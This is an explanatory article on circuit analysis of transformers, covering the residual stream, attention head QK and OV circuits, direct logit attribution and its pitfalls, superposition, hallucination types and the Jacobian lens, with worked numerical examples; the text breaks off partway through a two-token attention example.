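# Circuit analysis of transformers: how they store and move information, and where errors arise

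## What a transformer computes, and what counts as explaining it

Circuit analysis explains a given behaviour of a neural network by finding which internal parts produce it and how those parts connect. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Training produces these algorithms by adjusting the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the output fits the data, but it doesn't produce a description of them.

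Most large language models are transformers, a design Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. The decoder-only transformer, the variant commonly used to generate text, takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. A chatbot produces an answer by repeating this step, each time adding the newly chosen piece to the end of the text.

### From prompt to prediction

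A tokenizer first cuts a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt might become the five tokens "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is", where the leading spaces are part of the tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and mostly vectors of length 768. Commercial models are far larger. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers, and the vectors in large models can have tens of thousands of entries.

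Each token starts as a one-hot vector, a list of 50,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 at the token's index. Multiplying the embedding matrix $W_E$ by this vector picks out one column of the matrix, a vector of 768 numbers. The prompt is now five vectors, $x_1$ to $x_5$. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, because every later layer adds its output to it. The token " of" gets the same embedding wherever it appears, so the model also needs information about order. Some designs add a position vector to the embedding, while others use position only when attention heads compare tokens.

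Layers of two types then alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions, and consists of several heads working in parallel, here 12. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three small matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, each of length 64. The score between position $i$ and an earlier or equal position $j$ is the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$. A softmax (defined below) turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and the head adds a weighted average of the values to the stream:

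$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the head's QK circuit, which determines where it attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form its OV circuit, which determines what it writes when it attends to a given position. For example, at the position of " is", a head might put most of its weight on " France" and so carry information about France into the vector used to make the prediction. Because $j \le i$, no position receives information from later ones.

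An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} x_i)$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, four times its length. The function $g$ acts on each number separately; a simple choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps them back to a vector of length 768. Without $g$, a single matrix could replace the two, and the layer could compute only a linear function.

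Both formulas leave out layer normalisation, which modern models apply to a copy of the vector before passing it to each layer. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Before the scale and shift, $(1, 3, 5)$ and $(10, 30, 50)$ both become roughly $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Elhage and colleagues point out that every step of layer normalisation except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so an analyst can fold those steps into the neighbouring weights. The division still complicates analysis because it leaves one scaling factor at each position that depends on the input. Contributions that pass through different layers get different factors, so their sizes are hard to compare.

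After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at the final position into 50,000 logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax converts logits $z_k$ to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

If the only candidates were " Paris", " Lyon" and " the", with logits 6, 4 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Experiments therefore often measure the difference between the logits of a right answer and a wrong one.

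| Object | Shape | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot token | $n_{\text{vocab}}$ | 50,000 |
| Embedding $W_E$ | $d_{\text{model}} \times n_{\text{vocab}}$ | 768 × 50,000 |
| Residual vector $x_i$ | $d_{\text{model}}$ | 768, at each of 5 positions |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ of one head | $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | 64 × 768 |
| $W_O$ of one head | $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ | 768 × 64 |
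| Attention weights $A$ of one head | $n \times n$ | 5 × 5 |
| $W_{\text{in}}$ | $d_{\text{mlp}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | 3,072 × 768 |
| $W_{\text{out}}$ | $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{mlp}}$ | 768 × 3,072 |
| Unembedding $W_U$ | $n_{\text{vocab}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ | 50,000 × 768 |
| Logits at one position | $n_{\text{vocab}}$ | 50,000 |

### The linear algebra

All of this is matrix multiplication and addition, except for the softmax, the function $g$ and the division in layer normalisation. Most of the analysis therefore needs only a few ideas from linear algebra.

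The **dot product** of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so $(3,1)\cdot(1,1) = 3 + 1 = 4$. It is large when the vectors are long and point the same way, and zero when they are perpendicular, as with $(1,-1)\cdot(1,1) = 0$. The logit of " Paris" is the dot product of the final residual vector with the " Paris" row of $W_U$.

A **subspace** is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members. In the plane, the multiples of $(1,1)$ form a one-dimensional subspace, a line through the origin. The vector $(3,1)$ splits into a part on that line, its projection $(2,2)$, and a perpendicular remainder $(1,-1)$. A component that takes its input only from the line responds only to $(2,2)$. Two components can therefore use the same vector without interfering if their subspaces are perpendicular. However, a space cannot contain more mutually perpendicular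 directions than it has dimensions. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) remark in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, that a vocabulary usually has more tokens than the embedding has dimensions, so the token embeddings cannot all be perpendicular.

The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace its outputs fill, and a **low-rank matrix** is one whose rank is small for its size. Consider

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

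$M$ takes the dot product of its input with $(1,1)$ and multiplies $(2,1)$ by the result. It sends $(3,1)$ to $(8,4)$ and $(1,-1)$ to zero, and its rank is 1. The product $W_O W_V$ in an attention head has the same structure on a larger scale. It is a 768 × 768 matrix with almost 590,000 entries, but its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through a value vector of length 64. The weights fix which subspaces the head reads from and writes to, and the prompt changes only the information that passes between them.

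An **eigenvector** of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and the **eigenvalue** is the scaling factor. Since $M$ sends $(2,1)$ to $(6,3)$, the vector $(2,1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, while $(1,-1)$ has eigenvalue 0. A positive eigenvalue means that some pattern in the input comes out with the same sign, so eigenvalues are a rough test of whether a head copies.

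Eigenvalues are less helpful when inputs and outputs mean different things. The **singular value decomposition** handles that case by writing any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i \, (v_i \cdot x)$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly each piece acts. $M$ has one nonzero piece, with $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, $u = (2,1)/\sqrt{5}$ and $\sigma = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Dropping pieces with small singular values gives a simpler matrix that behaves almost the same. For example, the matrix with 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is close to the rank-one matrix with 3 and 0 on its diagonal.

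### What a circuit explanation claims

The idea of a circuit comes from work on images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and connection by connection. It introduced the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*. Its basic unit was the feature, a direction in the space of a layer's activations that stands for an interpretable property, such as a curve at a certain angle. A single neuron can be a feature, but often is not. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which an analyst cannot consider separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that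 the field has no universally agreed definition of a feature.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. One example is the curve detectors of InceptionV1, neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Each neuron has positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors with similar orientations, arranged along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues concluded that the later neuron detects a curve by checking for a matching piece of curve at each point along it. They then set all the weights by hand to match this account, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

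This makes a circuit claim falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. But each claim covers only a tiny part of the network, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. For the prompt about France, a circuit explanation would identify the heads and MLP layers responsible, describe what each one takes in and adds, and trace how their outputs raise the logit of " Paris". It would also have to predict which changes inside the model would stop " Paris" from having the highest logit.

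Finding information in a model is a weaker result. A researcher can record the vector at " France" and at thousands of other tokens, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the vector alone whether the token names a country. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several reasons for caution even when a probe is right nearly every time. The probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this by training probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only memorise. Nonlinear probes did well even on these labels, so their high accuracy on real labels was weaker evidence about the model than it seemed. Probes can also extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights.

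The more serious problem is that a model may not use the information a probe detects. Elazar and colleagues (2021) took properties that probes could detect, such as parts of speech, and removed them by projecting the probes' directions out of the activations. A probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably predict how much removing that property hurt the model's word prediction. By contrast, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at examples that test subject-verb agreement. Probes therefore sometimes find information that the model uses and sometimes do not, and telling which requires an intervention because a probe's accuracy is not enough.

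Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see how the output changes. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations during a run, to see whether the output changes as the feature's interpretation predicts. Ferrando and colleagues describe a case in which subtracting a "positive sentiment" direction made a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on another input.

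### From vision models to language models

In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, extended the programme to transformers, starting with models of at most two layers. They left out the MLP layers, partly because attention heads had no counterpart in InceptionV1 and needed a new mathematical treatment, which is easier to work out in isolation. MLP layers had also proved hard to analyse. In theory their neurons should have been easier to interpret than most other parts, because the function $g$ acts on each neuron separately and so encourages features to line up with neurons. In practice the researchers struggled even to form hypotheses about them, except for some neurons about 5% of the way through a model that responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

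They called this a major weakness of the work, and the parameter counts support that view. With the sizes in the table, one attention layer has about 2.4 million weights and one MLP layer about 4.7 million, so MLP layers hold two thirds of the weights outside the embeddings. An attention-only analysis cannot fully explain the remaining third either, because many attention heads exchange information with MLP layers. In a note from February 2023, Olah still named MLP layers as the paper's biggest weakness. The team suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

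Most of the mathematics was not new, as Elhage and colleagues say. Dong and colleagues, for instance, had already derived the same sum over paths while studying what attention networks can express. Elhage and colleagues' contribution in 2021 was to use the mathematics for reverse engineering.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the text the model was given. These two failures can look alike to someone who sees only the model's output.

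False recall occurs when the prompt supplies no source for the answer and the model produces a wrong one from what training stored in its weights. An example is completing "The capital of Australia is" with " Sydney". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, reports that three popular models all answered when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, but none got the title or the year right.

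The other failure occurs when the prompt does contain a source, such as a report to summarise, and the output departs from it. If the report places a firm's office in Lyon and the summary places it in Paris, that statement is unsupported, even if the firm has since moved to Paris and the statement is true.

Researchers make these distinctions differently. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, separates hallucination from factuality and judges one class, extrinsic hallucinations, against the model's training data. By that standard, a model that repeats an error from its training data has a factuality problem but has not hallucinated. The definition above is broader and counts the error as false recall. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes another scheme, from Huang and colleagues, that distinguishes factuality (correctness about the world)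 from faithfulness (adherence to the supplied context). This use of "faithfulness" can be confusing because in circuit analysis the word means how well a proposed circuit reproduces the original model.

The distinction matters for circuit analysis because the model would have had to get the correct answer from a different place in each case. The capital of Australia appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to produce it from its weights. "Lyon" appears earlier in the report, so attention heads have to move that information to the position where the model produces its answer.

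## How the residual stream stores information

The unembedding uses only the residual vector at the last position to predict the next token, so an answer has to reach that vector whether the model recalls it from its weights or copies it from the prompt. Heads and MLP layers also pass information to later layers only through residual vectors. To find the origin of a wrong answer, an analyst therefore has to know how these vectors hold information and how much of it can be traced to the component that wrote it.

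### The final vector is a sum

Take one position in the text. Let $x^{(0)}$ be its embedding and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ the vectors that the attention heads and MLP layers add to it. The stream is $x^{(0)} + c_1$ after the first component, $x^{(0)} + c_1 + c_2$ after the second, and at the end

$$x_{\text{final}} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

A model with 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, has 156 components, so its final vector is a sum of 157 terms. Ordinary code hides part of this sum. It stacks the results $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of all heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Cutting the matrix into one block per head shows that the result is the same:

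$$\begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \end{pmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2$$

The transformer as a whole is still nonlinear, since each $c_i$ depends nonlinearly on the terms before it. But once a run is over, the $c_i$ are fixed vectors, and they add up exactly. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is unusual. Even ResNets, the image networks closest to transformers in design, apply a nonlinear function to the stream itself or each time a layer accesses it.

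The sum also shows how two distant layers connect. Suppose an early MLP layer has neuron activations $a$ and writes $W_{\text{out}}\,a$, and a later one multiplies the stream by $W_{\text{in}}$. Leaving normalisation aside, the later layer receives

$$W_{\text{in}}\, x = W_{\text{in}}\, x^{(0)} + \dots + (W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}})\, a + \dots$$

The product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ acts like a set of weights connecting the early layer directly to the later one, and Elhage and colleagues call it the virtual weights. Each entry is the dot product of one neuron's output vector with another neuron's input vector. If the early neuron writes along $(2, 0, 1)$ and the later one reads along $(1, 1, -2)$, the entry is $2 + 0 - 2 = 0$, so the early neuron has no direct effect on the later one. Composition scores measure the size of such products for pairs of heads.

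Virtual weights are useful partly because the coordinates of the stream are arbitrary. Let $R$ be a rotation, so that $R^T R = I$. Suppose we replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream, including the embedding, by $RW$, and every matrix $W$ that reads from it, including the unembedding, by $W R^T$. Every stream vector $x$ becomes $Rx$, but every component still receives the same input, because $W R^T R x = W x$. The attention weights, neuron activations, logits and virtual weights therefore all stay the same. This also holds with normalisation, because the division left after folding depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves.

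The architecture therefore gives entry 17 of a residual vector no meaning of its own. Researchers usually say that the stream has no privileged basis. The hidden layer of an MLP does have one, because of the function $g$. In the stream, researchers look for meaningful directions instead of meaningful entries.

### Direct logit attribution

Some directions have a known meaning from the start, namely the unembedding vectors $u_t$ of the tokens. Since a logit is a dot product with one of them, the sum carries over to it:

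$$u_t \cdot x_{\text{final}} = u_t \cdot x^{(0)} + \sum_i u_t \cdot c_i$$

Each term $u_t \cdot c_i$ is the direct logit attribution of one component, the amount it adds to the logit directly rather than through its effect on later components.

In a toy example, the residual stream has three dimensions, and three components contribute to it at the last position of "The capital of France is". The embedding of " is" supplies $(0, 0, 2)$, an attention head adds $(3, 1, 0)$ and an MLP layer adds $(0, 2, -1)$. The final vector is $(3, 3, 1)$. The unembedding vectors are $(1, 1, 0)$ for " Paris", $(1, 0, 1)$ for " Lyon" and $(0, 0, 1)$ for " the".

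| Component | Output | " Paris" | " Lyon" | " the" | " Paris" minus " Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(0, 0, 2)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Attention head | $(3, 1, 0)$ | 4 | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| MLP layer | $(0, 2, -1)$ | 2 | −1 | −1 | +3 |
| Sum | $(3, 3, 1)$ | 6 | 4 | 1 | +2 |

The head adds the most to the logit of " Paris", but it adds nearly as much to the logit of " Lyon". It mainly raises the logits of French cities. The MLP layer produces most of the difference between them, and only the last column shows this.

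The final layer normalisation complicates the sum because it divides by a scale $s$ that depends on the whole final vector, and therefore on every component. Its linear steps can be folded into the unembedding, which gives each token what *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) calls its effective readout vector. The standard way to handle the division is to record $s$ during the run and treat it as fixed. Each component's share is then $u_t \cdot c_i / s$, and the shares again add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant.

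With RMSNorm, the example has $s = \sqrt{(9 + 9 + 1)/3} \approx 2.52$. Dividing every entry in the table by $s$ reduces the gap between " Paris" and " Lyon" to 0.79. Freezing the scale accurately describes the run that took place, but is less accurate about what would happen without a component. If the MLP layer's output were removed, the frozen scale would put the gap at $-1/2.52 \approx -0.40$. If the model were actually rerun without that output, the final vector would be $(3, 1, 2)$, the scale would fall to about 2.16, and the gap would be −0.46.

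*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used direct attribution to look for the source of errors in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, when it predicted the third letter of an acronym. The model often failed when the right letter was A or S, and direct attribution traced these failures mainly to a single head, 10.10 (layer 10, head 10). This identifies the head that wrote the wrong letter into the stream. An earlier component could still have caused the mistake by giving this head bad input, and direct attribution would not show it.

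### Subspaces and erasure

A stream of 768 dimensions can carry many separate signals, since each head writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions and the subspaces of two heads need not overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with long residual vectors, the token embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other layers.

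Components can only add to the stream, so whatever one writes stays there until another writes its negative. If the stream holds $(2, 2, 0)$, a later head can remove it by reading that vector and adding $(-2, -2, 0)$. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this "memory management" in some neurons, whose output weights pointed almost opposite to their input weights, and in some attention heads. These heads attended mostly to the current token and had OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, so they tended to write back a negative copy of what they read. The neurons and heads may delete information only in certain contexts, so their function may not be to free space.

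Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with residual vectors of length 512. To measure how much of a head's output $b$ remains in a later stream vector $a$, they used the projection ratio

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 when all of $b$ is still there and 0 when it is gone. They tracked head L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero) on 300 samples of training text. Its ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, and then dropped close to 0 in the attention layer of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of L0H2's output in the median case.

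To check that the six heads were reacting to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from the input the heads use to compute their values. The ratio after the attention layer then stayed at 0.91, compared with 0.12 in a normal run. So most of the erasure depended on the heads receiving L0H2's output.

Erasure can make direct logit attribution misleading. In the three-dimensional example, the method attributes an increase of 4 in the logit of " Paris" to an early head that writes $(2, 2, 0)$, and a decrease of 4 to a later head that writes $(-2, -2, 0)$. The total is right, but neither head affected the answer. In GELU-4L, the attributions of L0H2 and of the heads that erase it had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

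Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts on which direct logit attribution made L0H2 look important. For example, GELU-4L continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with " bottom", and the method credited L0H2 with favouring " bottom" over " top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution barely changed, so it could not have come from the prompt's content. The same replacement sharply changed the attributions of other heads that had scored highly on these prompts. The result covers one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking attributions with activation patching.

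### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues note that in a 50-layer model whose MLP layers have four neurons per residual stream dimension, the neurons in the first 25 layers outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1. The neurons therefore cannot all have mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition lets the stream represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. It works if few features are active at a time.

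The smallest example of storing more features than dimensions has one dimension and two features, one stored as $+1$ and the other as $-1$. If only the first is active, the stream holds 1. Reading along the two directions gives 1 and −1, and a ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both readings are right. If both are active, they cancel to 0 and the information is lost. When each feature is independently active 10% of the time, exactly one is active in 18% of cases and both in only 1%, so the model can store a second feature with only rare errors. If each were active 90% of the time, the error would occur in 81% of cases, and it would be better to store just one feature.

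*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU always stored only the two most important features. These experiments show when superposition helps a small network, but they are not enough to show that large models use it.

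The cost of superposition in a large vector is easy to estimate if the directions are random. Take two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, and rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis. Their dot product is then the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ entries add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and the typical size of the dot product is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Now let $k$ features be active, each with strength 1, and read along the direction of a feature that is not active. The result is a sum of $k$ small dot products with random signs. Their variances add up to $k/d$, so

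$$\text{typical noise} \approx \sqrt{k/d}$$

For $d = 4096$ and $k = 100$, the noise has a standard deviation of $10/64 \approx 0.16$, compared with a signal of 1 for an active feature. A component could decide whether a feature is present by checking whether the reading exceeds 0.5. Noise would have to reach 3.2 standard deviations to cause a false alarm, which happens for about 0.07% of inactive features. With 100,000 stored features, that is still about 70 false alarms, alongside the 100 features that are actually active. With only 25 active features, the noise drops to 0.08 and false alarms practically disappear. The number of false alarms therefore depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many the model has stored.

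Training can place features that often occur together further apart, which causes less interference than random directions would. In principle, leftover interference could still push a model towards a wrong answer, but neither the toy models nor this estimate shows how often it does.

### The J-space

If a stream vector is a sum of many overlapping features, an analyst needs a way to tell which are present. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. It works reasonably well in late layers and poorly in early ones, where the directions for concepts still differ from those of the output. Researchers can also train sparse feature dictionaries to split vectors into features, but this takes more compute.

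Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected the logit lens with calculus and tested the result on Anthropic's Claude models. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts by measuring how a tiny change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. This is a matrix of derivatives, and averaging it over positions and 1,000 prompts gives

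$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}\right]$$

The J-lens multiplies a stream vector by $J_\ell$, normalises the result and applies the unembedding $W_U$. This gives a ranked list of tokens that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one token, called that token's J-lens vector.

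There are more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can together span the entire stream. The J-space contains only positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A global workspace in language models* noted that some readers had mistaken the J-space for a linear subspace.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space by swapping the amounts of two J-lens vectors in the stream, leaving everything else unchanged and letting the run continue. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed " spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for " ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions with randomly chosen swap targets, the model gave the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5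 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

When the researchers swapped the intermediate concept, the animal, the change took effect earlier in the network than when they swapped the answer directly. This is what one would expect if the model works out the animal first, and they used it to argue against the possibility that the vector for " spider" already contained some of the vector for "8".

They also built vectors for intermediate concepts without using the J-lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-space content at its original value, so that later layers could not restore the concept there, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6% of cases.

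Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. Swapping " Spanish" for " French" in the J-space made Sonnet 4.5 name the language of a Spanish passage as French, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width, although the lens showed no sign of a character count. Number tokens appeared in the lens when the model was asked for the count.

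The J-space is also small. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, a median of about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the residual stream. Many of them are near-synonyms. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were visible at any point across these layers, and one or two in any single layer.

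Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero in the heaviest version of the test. The effect on factual recall was mixed. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, but on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the fact itself, Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. A wrong fact may therefore appear in the J-space in some settings but not in others, and Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will use it.

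In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of outside reviews invited by Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes trying to replicate the work with two collaborators on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps changed what the model reported, but only weakly. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, which weakens the evidence that this model works out the intermediate concept as a separate first step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The experiments on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimenter error or because the model is weaker. He still finds the case for a shared working memory convincing, but considers the J-lens a rough approximation to it, better for suggesting hypotheses than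 for confirming them.

Later papers report similar results. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found more "suppressed tokens" in Minerva-7B with the J-lens than with the logit lens at every depth, but the differences were small, such as 25 versus 21 in the later middle layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the tests on models that run the same layers several times. Of these, only Ouro showed a character count when asked for one and not otherwise.

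Two mathematical analyses help explain what the lens picks up. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret its readout in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* as an average over expected future outputs, dominated by the near future. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours what they call coherent features. They take no position on whether these features form a "global workspace".

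That phrase comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. The phrase has drawn more criticism than the measurements have. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels but note that a transformer largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains such information in the brain. Other reviewers in the same collection point out that the paper gives no evidence of separate specialised modules for a workspace to connect. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* reports the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's objection that the definition drops most requirements for a workspace except those that come with being reportable. He also notes that, by the paper's own account, the ordinary logit lens captures much of the same structure.

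The lens can only show concepts that have a single-token name, which limits its use for tracing errors. It also does not show how concepts relate, so " spider", " legs" and " eight" may all appear without any sign of which belongs to which. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, including most of those from roughly the first third of the model. A wrong intermediate concept in a readout is a good lead that a swap can test, but a readout with no wrong concepts does not rule out an error.

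## How one attention head moves information

Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. If a model's summary of a report says a firm's office is in Paris when the report says Lyon, a head may have read from the wrong place in the report, or read from the right place and written something misleading. The usual formula for attention doesn't show these two steps separately, but rearranging it gives one matrix for where a head attends and another for what it writes.

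### From queries, keys and values to two matrices

In the usual two-step form, a head's values and their weighted average are

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Although ordinary code concatenates the results of all heads first, each head in effect adds $W_O r_i$ to the stream at position $i$. Substituting the two formulas above gives the head's output directly in terms of residual vectors:

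$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The same substitution removes the queries and keys from the attention score:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$$

The products are more useful than the separate matrices for analysis, but less efficient for running a model. With vectors of length 768 and heads of dimension 64, each product has six times as many entries as the two matrices it replaces. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) points out that multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $G$ and $W_K$ by the transposed inverse of $G$ changes the queries and keys but leaves $W_{QK}$, and so every score, the same. A single entry of a query vector therefore has no meaning of its own, and the same holds for value vectors.

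To see why attending and writing are separate, place the residual vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$. The head's outputs are then the columns of

$$h(X) = W_{OV}\, X A^T$$

Multiplying by $A^T$ on the right mixes columns, which moves information between positions. Multiplying by $W_{OV}$ on the left changes each column independently. The two steps give the same result in either order. Elhage and colleagues write the whole operation as the tensor product $A \otimes W_{OV}$, which applies $A$ across positions and $W_{OV}$ to each vector.

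If two positions attend to the same token with the same weight, they receive the same vector from it. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation between attention weights and the vectors they scale by imagining that the model runs twice. The first run only records the attention weights. The second run reuses them, which makes the logits of an attention-only model a linear function of the input tokens, apart from normalisation.

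Attention weights alone don't show how much information a head moves. When the text contains nothing relevant to a head, the head often puts most of its weight on a default token whose value vector is small, so it writes almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector before displaying it. An error that an earlier layer wrote into $x_j$ can change where a head attends, what it writes, or both, because the head's two matrices both act on $x_j$.

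### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose the text consists of " France" and " is", residual vectors have three entries, and the head has dimension 1:

$$x_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

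The two products are

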